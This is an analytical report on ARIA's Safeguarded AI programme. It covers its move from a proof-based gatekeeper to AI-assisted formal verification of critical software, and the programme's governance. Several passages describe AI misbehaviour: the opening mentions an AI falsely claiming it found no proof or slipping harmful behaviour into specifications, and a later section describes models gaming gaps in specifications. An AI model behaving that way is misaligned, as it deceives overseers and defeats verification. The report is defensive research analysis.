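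A proof checker gives no protection if an AI system that helps to write a specification leaves out a danger, adds harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't mention, or claims that it failed to find a proof when it had not really tried. The system could also exploit a fault in the checker. Ammann wants to fund work on proof checkers partly because AI will soon generate proofs on a very large scale. That work would remove the risk of faulty checkers, but protection against the other problems depends on people noticing what is missing.

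Work finished early would keep much of its value if models later became harder to steer. If AI finds a correct proof in 2027 about a firewall that people have specified properly, the proof will still be correct in 2030 however the newest models behave. But engineers would find it harder to update the firewall or verify new systems. This is a good reason to protect the most important systems first. The ecosystem pathway also depends more on steerability than the demonstrations do, because it needs AI to keep working for outsiders for years.

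Ammann does not know how quickly verification will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, or whether this will justify another call for applications in 2027. Even if a call opened in January 2027, teams would have less than a year to work, because ARIA would first have to select them and sign contracts. She is also unsure how to maintain the toolkit after the programme ends, and how companies can sell verified products without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable. A company might, for example, change its software for a customer without repeating the proof.

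### Is international agreement on gatekeepers still unlikely?

In May 2026 Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Governments have since talked more about controlling AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

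On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and seek a "Manchester Compact" there. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Krasodomski, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

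These initiatives make some kind of agreement look more likely than it did in May. But none of them, as announced, would stop a powerful AI system from acting until somebody had proved its actions safe. Ammann's judgement about that specific arrangement still looks right. Governments can agree on human control while disagreeing about what it requires, but a rule about gatekeepers would need a shared technical standard and some way to detect cheating.

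ARIA's decisions have also made agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Diplomats who wanted to include gatekeepers in a 2027 compact would need to point to a working example, and ARIA cancelled the phases that were supposed to build one. The present programme could still help with independent checks, because countries could exchange proof certificates. Ammann's plan does not depend on the diplomacy, but it could be useful if the diplomacy succeeds.

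### The two theses compared

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Tests cannot show that powerful AI is safe to release, and competition pushes developers to release it anyway | AI produces software and other designs faster than people can verify them |
| Mechanism | A gatekeeper lets an AI system act only after a proof of safety, and a demonstration builds consensus for this rule | AI agents make proofs cheap, so that engineers can verify many more important systems |
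| Who must act | Rival AI developers and their governments, together | Software maintainers, infrastructure operators and regulators, largely one by one |
| Measure of success | A safeguarded system beats existing operations in a critical setting, and scientists accept the approach as viable | Credible demonstrations and a toolkit by the end of 2027, then use by others |
| Role of world models | Central: every guarantee depends on a model of the AI system's surroundings | Still necessary, but the first models describe software, hardware and attackers |

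The biggest strategic change is that the new plan can begin with a single willing user. A water company that installs verified software is safer whatever other companies do. Under the 2024 thesis, a developer that chose the safe path could lose badly if its rival did not.

Another problem is that companies may have too little incentive to buy verified components that would benefit society. Suppose a component costs a water company £1m and saves it £0.6m in expected losses, while saving its customers another £2m. Society would gain £1.6m, but the company would lose £0.4m and might reasonably decline to buy it. Cheaper proofs would help by lowering the component's price. Otherwise, somebody would have to pay a subsidy, or the law would have to make the company responsible for more of its customers' losses.

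The new plan also protects against fewer dangers than Dalrymple's would have, though his was much less likely to win the agreement it needed. Verified software can make it harder for a criminal or a rogue AI system to break into a power station, but it does much less against mass persuasion or an engineered virus. The new plan places no general limit on what AI companies may release.

World models become less prominent because verifying a program requires describing only a small part of the world. They return in the later applications Ammann hopes for, such as energy, transport and medical devices. For climate science and economics, she suggests checking whether a model is consistent, because nobody can prove it is correct. A checker could find, for instance, that two parts of an economic model assume different populations, even if nobody knows which figure is right.

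### What became of the gatekeeper

ARIA has given up the idea of a general rule that powerful AI may act only through a gatekeeper. Ammann discusses that rule in her thesis only as part of the original plan. By November 2026, ARIA's funding page mentioned the gatekeeper only when describing an old call for applications.

Several of the gatekeeper's parts remain. Ammann still describes automated systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. She also keeps specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An operator might one day use such a system to run a factory or balance a power grid, even if AI developers had made no agreement with each other.

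The programme also funds work on containing AI agents as part of its cybersecurity projects. Containment is a simpler safeguard than the gatekeeper. For example, engineers could prove from the software alone that a container would never let an agent open a hospital's patient records. To let the agent change patients' treatment, a gatekeeper would need a model of how the change would affect the patients.

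## Cybersecurity as the first test, from May 2026

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, the same day Ammann published the new thesis. It offered £20m to test the hypothesis that AI can make formal methods a practical way to defend critical software on a large scale. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. Specialists had already used them to build a few systems that skilled attackers could not break, but the work was too slow and expensive to use on the software most people depend on.

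### Why ARIA thinks defenders can win

Defenders have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. ARIA argues that the attacker's advantage comes from how people now build software, and that defenders could reverse it. This argument applies to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine over a network or other connection. Such an attack succeeds when some input makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If engineers specify everything the program may do, and prove that no input can make it do anything else, no such attack can succeed.

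The usual alternative is to find and repair faults one at a time, and AI has made this much faster. In the 2025 final of a DARPA competition, teams used AI to search for faults that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA, the teams found 86% of the faults and repaired 68% of those, or about 58% of the total. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had repaired only about 9% of the total. Despite this rapid progress, about 42% of the planted faults remained, and attackers have similar tools. ARIA points out that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious.

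ARIA's argument does not cover social engineering, such as phishing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. It also leaves out badly configured systems, tampering with a supplier's products, and physical side channels, such as working out a secret from a chip's power use. ARIA recommends other defences against these.

ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. The European Commission put the cost of cybercrime at £5 trillion in 2020, and 30% of that is £1.5 trillion. But criminals who could no longer break into software might turn to phishing, so society would save less than the full cost of the attacks that proofs prevented.

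Even within pure cyber, a proof protects only the layers of the machine it covers. In July 2023, attackers took more than $60m from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). They exploited a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A proof about Curve's source code would not have revealed the flaw.

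ARIA therefore wants proofs to extend to the compiled program and eventually the hardware. Engineers often lack the precise definitions this requires, because chip designers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose. Defenders might in principle be able to specify everything a computer can do, but for most computers nobody has done so.

### What engineers had proved without AI

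ARIA's main evidence that proofs can stop real attackers comes from HACMS, which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, set it up. Its engineers worked on vehicles, including small drones, a helicopter and cars. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) discusses what the programme's methods could and could not do.

They set out to verify only some of the code. They wrote critical flight software in restricted programming languages that prevent common faults, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. On the helicopter, they also used seL4, the verified core of an operating system, to keep programs apart, so that unverified software could run on the same computer without being able to interfere with the verified parts.

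At the start of DARPA's programme, a red team could easily take over the vehicles. Later, the red team had six weeks to break into the helicopter, a Boeing Little Bird that can fly with or without a pilot. They started with control of its camera software and could crash that software, but they could not reach the flight controls. Because the red team started inside the system, this is strong evidence that verified software can contain an attack. However, some weaknesses may have remained, and DARPA had chosen critical parts small enough for specialists to verify.

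seL4's 9,300 lines of code took 27 person-years of work, which is about 340 lines per person per year, or between one and two per working day. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

Extending such proofs is still slow. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, completed the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors. This finished the set of main proofs for those processors, more than two years after Proofcraft announced the first in April 2024. In June 2026 it also verified a version of seL4 for real-time uses such as cars, on a different kind of processor, after what it called considerable effort. ARIA can use these projects as a demanding standard of quality, and AI should be able to complete such proofs faster.

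### Six weeks to build and one to attack

ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, and one independent red team to attack it. Each blue team would receive about £2.5m to £3.5m and typically have two to four people. ARIA expected a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle, or up to £1.6m over eight cycles. That is roughly half the award, which shows that ARIA expected AI to do much of the work.

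In the first six weeks of a cycle, a blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch this work and prepare. It spends the seventh week attacking the component, then reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful attack. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

Changing targets often makes sense when a proof that is too hard for AI in September may be easy by March. But the short cycle gives ARIA's red team only one week to attack, much less than the HACMS red team had with the helicopter. ARIA also expected its red team to handle three to five blue teams at once. Preparation and AI tools should help, but a week of failed attacks will be fairly weak evidence that a component is secure. Teams may also prefer components they can finish in six weeks. ARIA tries to prevent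 this by looking for a series of targets in which each success makes a harder one possible.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. An interim milestone and workshop follow after three cycles, in mid-February 2027 at the earliest. The work ends in November 2027, after a final showcase. The 65 weeks from start to finish leave time for eight cycles, or probably seven with ARIA's planned breaks.

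### How ARIA will judge the teams

ARIA listed nine criteria for a successful project but gave them no weights or minimum scores. Some concern the choice of target, which should protect something many other systems depend on, such as a gateway between an office network and a factory's machinery. Others concern the quality of the claim. The specification should be precise and complete, the threat model (the account of what an attacker can do) should be realistic, and the formal claim should be strong and checkable by machine. The team must also state clearly what its proof leaves out or assumes.

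The component then has to withstand the red team's attacks. It must also be fast enough and easy enough to maintain that people will use it, and the team building it needs a credible plan for getting it adopted. ARIA describes adoption as the programme's ultimate test of success.

The remaining criterion is whether AI greatly expands what the team can specify, build, prove or attack in the time available. This is the most direct test of the hypothesis, but it is hard to apply because no team will do the same project without AI. ARIA could ask each team to record its hours of expert work, and ask independent specialists who have not seen the result to estimate how long the job would take by hand. Without that comparison, it might be unclear whether a project succeeded because of AI or because ARIA had chosen good engineers.

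Outsiders will be able to check some of this themselves because teams must publish every specification and proof. Teams keep ownership of their software, but if a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

### From threat model to proof: a network for a water company

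One of ARIA's six example targets is software that controls a private network built with WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypting traffic between devices. The control software determines which devices may connect to each other and sends them the keys and settings they need.

Suppose a water company has a laptop, a printer and a pump on such a network. Its policy is that the laptop may connect to the pump but the printer may not. In ARIA's threat model, the attacker can read or alter the control messages, try to register a device of their own, or take over one legitimate device and use it to reach others. They may also try to use a device after the company has withdrawn its access. In simplified form, the specification is:

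Accepts(r, d) ⇒ Registered(d) and Permitted(d, r), for all devices d and r.

In words, if device r accepts connections from device d, then d is registered and the policy permits it to reach r.

The proof works like the one for the water tank. At the start, no device accepts any connections, so the rule holds. The team then shows that no operation can break the rule:

- Registering a device adds no connections.
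- Approving a device adds only connections that the policy permits.
- Replacing a device's key cancels the old key and leaves the connections as they were.
- Changing the policy removes every connection that it no longer permits.
- Withdrawing a device's access removes all its connections along with its registration.

The rule therefore holds after any sequence of these operations. Suppose a programming mistake means that withdrawing the laptop's access deletes the laptop from the company's register but leaves its key on the pump. A tester checking only the register would see nothing wrong, but the proof would fail at the last operation because the pump still accepts a device that is no longer registered.

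The problem is harder if the pump loses contact with the control software just before somebody steals the laptop. The company withdraws the laptop's access, but the message cannot reach the pump, which may go on accepting the laptop. The team could prove only that the control software calculates the right settings, and ignore whether the pump receives them. That proof would be easier, but it would not stop the thief. A better design would make every permission expire after an hour unless the control software renewed it. The team could then prove that a stolen laptop can connect for at most an hour after the company withdraws its access, provided the pump's clock is right. A proof checker would accept either proof, so people have to notice that only the second deals with the theft.

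ARIA also suggests taking WireGuard's encryption and the system that issues identities on trust. If a criminal persuades a manager to approve the criminal's laptop, the verified software will work as specified and connect it.

### Eight projects and a rolling call

By mid-October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, although in the call it had planned for at most six blue teams and one red team. If each award were the size ARIA planned for blue teams, the eight would cost at least £20m. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

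An example in the call shows one way to contain an AI agent. The agent runs in its own compartment and holds digital tokens that it cannot forge, each of which lets it use a particular file, tool or network connection. If a malicious web page takes control of the agent, the agent can still do only what its tokens allow. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about how the agent thinks. But an agent allowed to send email could still send a harmful message, so somebody must decide which tokens it should have.

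A team that started on time would have finished its first cycle in late October. ARIA's funding page listed no results in mid-November. Even a good result from one cycle would be weak evidence for a hypothesis about scale.

ARIA kept the call open to new blue teams. It had planned to review applications about once a month but switched to quarterly batches. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, applications for one batch closed on 31 October and ARIA was due to notify applicants on 30 November. ARIA expected to fund only a few projects this way and might choose none. As of mid-November, it had not set dates for the next batch.

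Teams funded in the next batch may have about eight months for their projects, although ARIA originally planned for at least ten. If the batch closes at the end of January 2027 and ARIA takes as long to decide as before, the winners will hear at the end of February and could sign contracts by late March.

### How much software AI can already verify

The "vericoding" benchmark of 2025 tested whether ordinary AI models could turn formal specifications into verified programs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many steps of a proof automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Because the researchers provided the specifications, the benchmark did not test whether a model could work out what a program should do.

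Researchers have improved on those results quickly. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, a system that divides a proof among many agents and tries different steps in parallel. It comes close to solving all of the current benchmarks, so the researchers made a much harder test by translating solutions to competitive programming problems from Rust into Lean.

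Specialised proof systems may not be necessary. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than software built specifically to guide AI through proofs. This supports Dalrymple's decision not to spend £18m on specialised AI.

The same paper points out that earlier tests consisted almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time, and left out programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. Much of the software ARIA wants to protect is of this second, more difficult kind. One of ARIA's example targets is a server for SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The server has to handle interruptions safely at any moment, and an error in this handling once put millions of machines at risk.

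Results from real projects are more informative than benchmarks. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes work on Move, a programming language used for cryptocurrencies. People working with AI took 27 working days to verify the part of Move that prevents unsafe use of memory. The estimate for doing this without AI was five to six months, so the work was about four or five times faster with AI. Nobody did the work without AI to check that estimate.

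The most impressive result so far is a proof about the code of Signal, whose encryption protects messages on its own app and on WhatsApp. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had proved important security properties of this code, down to the machine instructions. The project took four weeks, according to reports quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). People and AI models first turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean, although a summary on DeepMind's page gives the figure as over three million.

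DeepMind also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known security flaws, and it correctly showed that these versions could not be verified. This is a good check on the specifications, because a specification weak enough to permit anything would have allowed the old flaws. But it cannot show whether the specifications would catch new kinds of flaw. ARIA's red team has the harder job of looking for those.

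The agents marked 1% of the codebase for people to re-examine, which DeepMind presented as a massive time saving. If that means 1% of six million lines of proof, it is still 60,000 lines, more than six times the length of seL4's code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covered only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole software library. A reader of Schneier's blog commented that secure encryption is of little use if the phone is not secure, since an attacker can read the messages there.

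Some companies already use proofs of this kind in their products. Curve, the exchange that lost money in 2023, is the first paying customer of Sequent, a London start-up. As Dina explains, Sequent's AI searches for proofs, and a separate checker that contains no AI accepts or rejects them. Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from depositors in one type of fund on the exchange. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verifying new code for the library that provides encryption in Windows and Azure.

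These results strongly support the modest part of ARIA's hypothesis, that AI makes proofs practical for compact components with a clear purpose. There is much less evidence about larger systems. A complete server has many interacting parts, and its owners change it constantly, so somebody has to keep the proof up to date for years. Researchers have begun to study larger tasks. *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build whole verified repositories, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether AI can fix real software problems and prove the repairs correct.

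### Why a theorem is easier to state than a specification

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that AI systems also produce machine-checked proofs for competition mathematics problems. But in mathematics, people usually agree on what a theorem states. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with its formal version in a few minutes, however long the proof is.

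Software rarely comes with such a statement. The official standards for SSH are long documents in English, and ARIA notes that when researchers turned them into precise rules, they found that even mature programs broke some of the rules. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that success in formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code, where the specifications have to be explicit and small side conditions matter.

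A password check shows how a specification can be precise and still miss an attack. Suppose the specification requires the program to accept the right password and reject all others. A program that compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mistake could be proved to meet it. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password letter by letter.

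This takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. Without the timing information, the attacker might need 26⁸, or about 209 billion. Cryptographers know about this danger and write code that always takes the same time, but the proof protects users only if the specification includes that requirement. A red team that found the weakness would help the next proof cover it.

Some programming tasks do come with a clear specification. For example, when engineers make a program faster, the new version should give the same results as the old one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) finds that agents can make such improvements and prove them correct, even when the changes reorder the program's calculations. But a new version that behaves exactly like the old one will also keep any security flaws in that behaviour.

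Gaps in a specification may become more dangerous as AI improves. A person writing a compression program knows that it should make files smaller, even if the specification omits this. An AI system rewarded for passing the proof checker has no reason to meet a requirement that the engineers left out. At DeepMind, Sequent co-founder Ramana Kumar previously studied how AI systems find shortcuts that satisfy a rule as written but defeat its purpose. ARIA's example targets included a verified proof checker, but even a verified checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong specification.

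## How the programme fits ARIA's remit for high-risk research

It is still uncertain whether AI can verify important software on a large scale, and ARIA has offered £20m to find out. Parliament created ARIA to take risks like this with public money. Parliament also freed the agency from some of the scrutiny that other public bodies face, which makes it harder to tell whether a programme has failed.

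### Permission to fail

Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows, but does not require, ARIA to "give particular weight" to research that could bring significant benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". This covers only failures of research and its applications. In other matters, such as legal and operational risk, the government expects ARIA to be as careful as any other public body. The Act would therefore protect ARIA if certified controllers turned out to be impossible, but not if ARIA failed to keep track of its spending.

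ARIA must also consider how its work could benefit the UK through economic growth, invention or a better quality of life. It may pay for research abroad.

The UK Parliament expected even failed research to be useful. Its *Explanatory Notes* to the Bill give the example of scientists who find their goal unachievable but discover another promising technology on the way.

The government originally planned to give ARIA £800m, according to the explanatory notes to the Act. By September 2025 the budget was £1bn over five years, compared with $4bn a year for DARPA. Both figures come from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), the record of a session with ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, and its then chief executive, Ilan Gur. Safeguarded AI's £59m is about 6% of ARIA's £1bn budget.

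### Who can hold ARIA to account

When the programme began, ARIA's money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA, not ministers, chooses its programmes. Most public bodies need approval for each large project, but the Treasury approved a single business case for all of ARIA's work. ARIA therefore didn't need the government's approval when it launched Safeguarded AI or when it changed the programme's aims. Clifford told the committee that when ARIA draws its money, officials on both sides discuss finance, not the merits of each programme.

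The table combines the Act, the framework agreement and the evidence to the committee.

| Who | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Set the budget, appoint the chair and most other non-executive board members, give directions on national security | Do not choose programmes |
| Parliament | Votes the money, questions ARIA's leaders, must approve any plan to dissolve the agency | The government cannot dissolve ARIA before 2032 |
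| Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office | Audits the accounts every year, may examine value for money and see grant recipients' documents | A normal audit of the accounts does not assess the research |
| ARIA's board | Sets the overall appetite for risk and checks procedures | Does not choose projects |
| Sponsoring department | Formally reviews ARIA after ten years, in 2032 | Needs ARIA's agreement for an earlier review |

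The formal review will come more than four years after Safeguarded AI ends. A value-for-money examination could come much sooner, and the auditors could read the funded teams' documents as well as ARIA's own. The examination is therefore the best existing way to get an independent judgement on the programme.

### Directors with a deadline

ARIA took its director model from DARPA, which hires experts for a few years and gives each one money and wide discretion to pursue an ambitious goal. The model's main purpose is to avoid decisions by committee. Suppose two reviewers score a bold proposal 10 and 2 out of 10, and both score a safe one 7. The safe proposal wins on average score, although the bold one might be worth far more if the enthusiastic reviewer is right. At ARIA, outside reviewers advise, but the director chooses and the chief executive approves.

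The time limit is meant to balance this freedom, because directors who know they will leave within three to five years have less reason to protect a failing programme for the sake of their careers. ARIA also rejects the assumption that progress comes from continuity, and designs its programmes to outlive the people who started them. It recruits directors in groups, roughly every other year, which gives it a regular chance to bring in different kinds of people. Three-quarters of the first group had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA looked for more people from industry and start-ups for the second.

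Dalrymple's decision to drop the Machine Learning award shows that an ARIA director can give up a central part of his own plan. It is weaker evidence for the time limit, because he dropped the award while still in post and his reasons concerned progress in AI.

The model also makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. Gur told the committee that he and his 16 directors could between them explain any decision the agency had made, but those explanations are lost when people leave. Four people decided to end the Machine Learning award: Dalrymple, Ammann, Gur and the chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron. By July 2026 all four had left those posts, although Ammann and Rowstron had taken new roles at ARIA. A written record of each decision and its reasons therefore matters more at ARIA than at an agency with permanent managers.

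Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur in February 2026, has a connection with the new plan because she created HACMS, which ARIA says DARPA named its most influential programme of the decade. She did not originate the change, since Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the leading idea for a demonstration before she took up her post. Her experience should help her recognise a weak verification project, but she may find it harder than an outsider would to doubt the approach that made her reputation. That is a good reason to have independent people judge the results.

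### Changing minds and bringing large returns

An ARIA programme must seek a capability that changes what people think is possible or valuable, could bring massive social and economic returns, and is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA. Dalrymple and Ammann both list these three tests at the start of their theses.

As a plan, the 2024 thesis easily passed the first test, because a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones would have surprised many experts.

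It is less clear that the 2026 thesis passes. In 2024 Dalrymple excluded verified software from the Applications area because AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable. Ammann answers that HACMS showed only that it was possible in principle, because the effort needed for a proof grew too quickly with the size of the system. She wants to change what people believe about how large a system can be verified and how much effort it takes. This is reasonable, but Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's code has probably begun to change those beliefs already. By late 2027, a team would have to verify something much larger, or keep a proof up to date while engineers constantly change the software, to surprise anyone who follows the field.

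Clifford described a stricter version of the second test to the committee, under which ARIA should start a programme only if its success would justify the agency's existence even if every other programme failed. Under the 2024 thesis, a single application worth billions of pounds would have met that standard.

For the 2026 thesis, ARIA estimates that a robust defence against pure cyber attacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. If the UK's share is about 3%, similar to its share of the world economy, the defence would be worth £30bn a year to the UK. Achieving 1% of that benefit would save £300m a year and repay ARIA's entire £1bn budget in less than four years. The programme could therefore pass even if ARIA's estimate is several times too high, provided that operators install what the teams build.

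Much of the benefit would go to other countries because anyone will be able to use the open-source toolkit. The Act allows this because it merely requires ARIA to consider benefits to the UK. ARIA also hopes to build lasting British expertise in combining formal methods with AI. That expertise could matter more to the UK than owning the software, but only if the experts stay after the grants end.

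### Would it happen without ARIA?

Most of ARIA's original case was that others were neglecting the subject, as Dalrymple's count of AI conference papers had suggested in 2023.

Two years later he applied the same test to his own plan. He told ARIA he now expected that many of the abilities he had wanted the Machine Learning team to develop would soon arrive "by default". If companies were going to produce them anyway, ARIA had little reason to spend £18m on them. This was a sensible use of the third test, but the work that replaced the award must also pass it.

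#### How much others are spending

Companies rarely publish what they spend on verification, so the available figures show only how large the other possible funders are.

| Funder | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m over about four years, or roughly £15m a year | The whole programme |
| ARIA's cybersecurity call | £20m | Verified software and attacks on it |
| DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which Fisher used to run | $500m portfolio | More than 50 programmes, many on other subjects |
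| DARPA as a whole | $4bn a year | All its research |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder | Over £9.5bn a year | All subjects |

The UKRI figure comes from The Independent, and the figure for Fisher's old office comes from ARIA. Only a small part of the larger budgets goes to verification, so the table does not show that anyone outspends ARIA on it. Judging by the table, though, ARIA's contribution could soon look small if a big agency or an AI company made verification a priority.

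Recent results are better evidence than these budgets. Google DeepMind's work on Signal, Microsoft's on Windows encryption, Sequent's on Curve and the Lean organisation's on zlib all went ahead without ARIA's toolkit.

#### What ARIA could still add

ARIA argues that the toolkit will become more useful as AI improves, whereas a specially trained model might soon have been out of date. A better model can find longer proofs, and people then need better ways to store, check and review them. This explains why ARIA moved the money from training a model to building tools, but not why ARIA must build them, since the companies that make the models could do so too.

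The case for ARIA funding is stronger for some parts of the programme than for others. Few companies would pay mathematicians to design a general language for describing power grids, epidemics and neural networks, because any product is many years away and competitors could use the results. The Theory work is therefore unlikely to happen elsewhere on the same scale, though nobody knows whether it will prove useful. Much the same is true of the work on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

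Infrastructure is a more doubtful fit for ARIA's remit, because companies that want their AI agents to write proofs already have a commercial reason to make proof software faster and easier for agents to use. ARIA's best argument is that its version will be open to everyone and will not depend on one company's models.

In cybersecurity, a technology company has good reasons to verify its own products or a famous piece of software, but less reason to verify a gateway that protects many small water companies, since each of them would pay little and most of the benefit would go to their customers. ARIA also requires its teams to publish every specification and proof, and it pays independent experts to attack the result, whereas a company might do neither.

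ARIA can add value by getting work done sooner, even if others would eventually do it. Suppose a verified component would prevent £24m of damage a year, or £2m a month, and ARIA pays a team £3m to build it. If somebody else would have built an equally good component later, the grant pays for itself only if it brings the component forward by at least a month and a half. If only one such project in five succeeds, the successful one must arrive seven and a half months earlier, on average, to cover the cost of all five. This could be hard to achieve because AI is improving so quickly. ARIA would do best to choose targets that companies have little reason to verify.

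### What counts as failure?

ARIA's leaders have given different answers to this question. Gur told the committee that the only failure was seeing that something wasn't working and not acting. By this standard, the cancellations were successes. But a programme could always meet this standard by changing direction promptly, even if it never produced anything useful.

Clifford suggested a better test, which is that the work has failed if it still depends on ARIA after three to five years and nobody else wants to take it over. Outsiders can apply this test to Safeguarded AI from 2028 by checking whether anyone else is paying to maintain the toolkit and the verified components.

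In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), Fisher says that each ARIA programme has a "North Star", or main goal, and measures of progress towards it. She accepts missing the goal if people learn something from the programme. Her example is a DARPA project that failed to make synthetic blood. Its manager saw that the same technology might help make vaccines faster, and gave some money to Moderna, then a small company, which later became famous for its mRNA vaccines.

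The story shows why a funder should look for unexpected uses of failed research. But it is a poor guide to judging a programme while it is running, because nobody can know which failures will prove so useful. People also remember the failed projects that led to vaccines and forget the ones that led nowhere.

The cancelled phases of Safeguarded AI do poorly by Fisher's standard. ARIA learned that AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, but mostly from METR's measurements and new commercial models, which would have existed without the programme. It did not learn whether a certified controller can compete with an uncertified one. The early Applications teams did produce some knowledge, such as what pharmaceutical companies need.

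#### The case for changing direction quickly

In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), Clifford says that the freedom to stop projects and redirect money is the essence of good stewardship when risk and reward are both unusually high. A funder that honours its commitment to a project it no longer believes in wastes money that could go to a better one. Stopping the Machine Learning award before choosing a winner was also much cheaper than closing a new institution a year later would have been.

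ARIA spent £152.3m in 2025–26, about 17% less than the £183.9m it was authorised to spend. Any government money that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the financial year normally lapses, which gives a public body a reason to spend it before then. The underspend suggests that ARIA can resist this pressure, though it probably also reflects ordinary delays in a growing agency.

#### The case against moving targets

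Ammann's plan to keep revising what counts as ambitious could make the programme look more successful without improving the research, because a programme that can choose its target late is much more likely to meet it. Suppose a programme has five possible targets, each with an independent one-in-five chance of success. If it must name one at the start, it has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it can wait and name one that works, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

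Quick decisions can also mean that what ARIA tells Parliament is soon out of date. On 3 September 2025, Clifford told the committee that ARIA was not yet moving large amounts of money between programmes according to what worked, but soon would be. Gur praised a Safeguarded AI project in which the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca were looking for ways to let AI control the manufacture of medicines. About a month later ARIA stopped the £18m award, and in early 2026 it cancelled the next phase of Applications. ARIA had not yet made these decisions at the time of the hearing, so the MPs could not have asked about them.

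Sudden changes also do harm that does not appear in ARIA's accounts. Research groups had spent months preparing bids for the Machine Learning award. If researchers come to expect such cancellations, some of the best may not apply next time. Allison Gardner, an MP on the committee, raised a related worry that three years is often too short for difficult research. She was not reassured that ARIA would differ from other funders of short projects.

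#### What official reviewers have said

Official scrutiny has so far dealt mainly with money and procedure. ARIA reports a clean external audit opinion, which is good evidence that its accounts are reliable but not that its research is valuable. The committee asked how directors decide that a project has failed, and why ARIA had spent only £16.5m on research in two years. Gur replied that the agency had committed about £400m to programmes lasting three to five years, so it would spend the money gradually. Research spending then rose to £128.5m in 2025–26, which supports his explanation.

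The National Audit Office examined a similar problem at UKRI and, according to The Independent, recommended that UKRI develop a culture of well-managed risk-taking and better data for decisions, and work with the government to define more clearly what its spending should achieve. The recommendations concern UKRI rather than ARIA, but they show that the auditors see no conflict between taking risks and having clear goals. ARIA could likewise leave a director free to change the method, or even the goal, while keeping a public record of the programme's original commitments.

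### What an outsider can check

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which members of the public can demand documents from most public bodies. The committee's chair pointed out that DARPA has no such exemption. Clifford replied that a small agency needs to limit its paperwork, and that ARIA publishes more than most such organisations. People can still ask the sponsoring department for information it holds about ARIA, and ask ARIA itself for environmental information.

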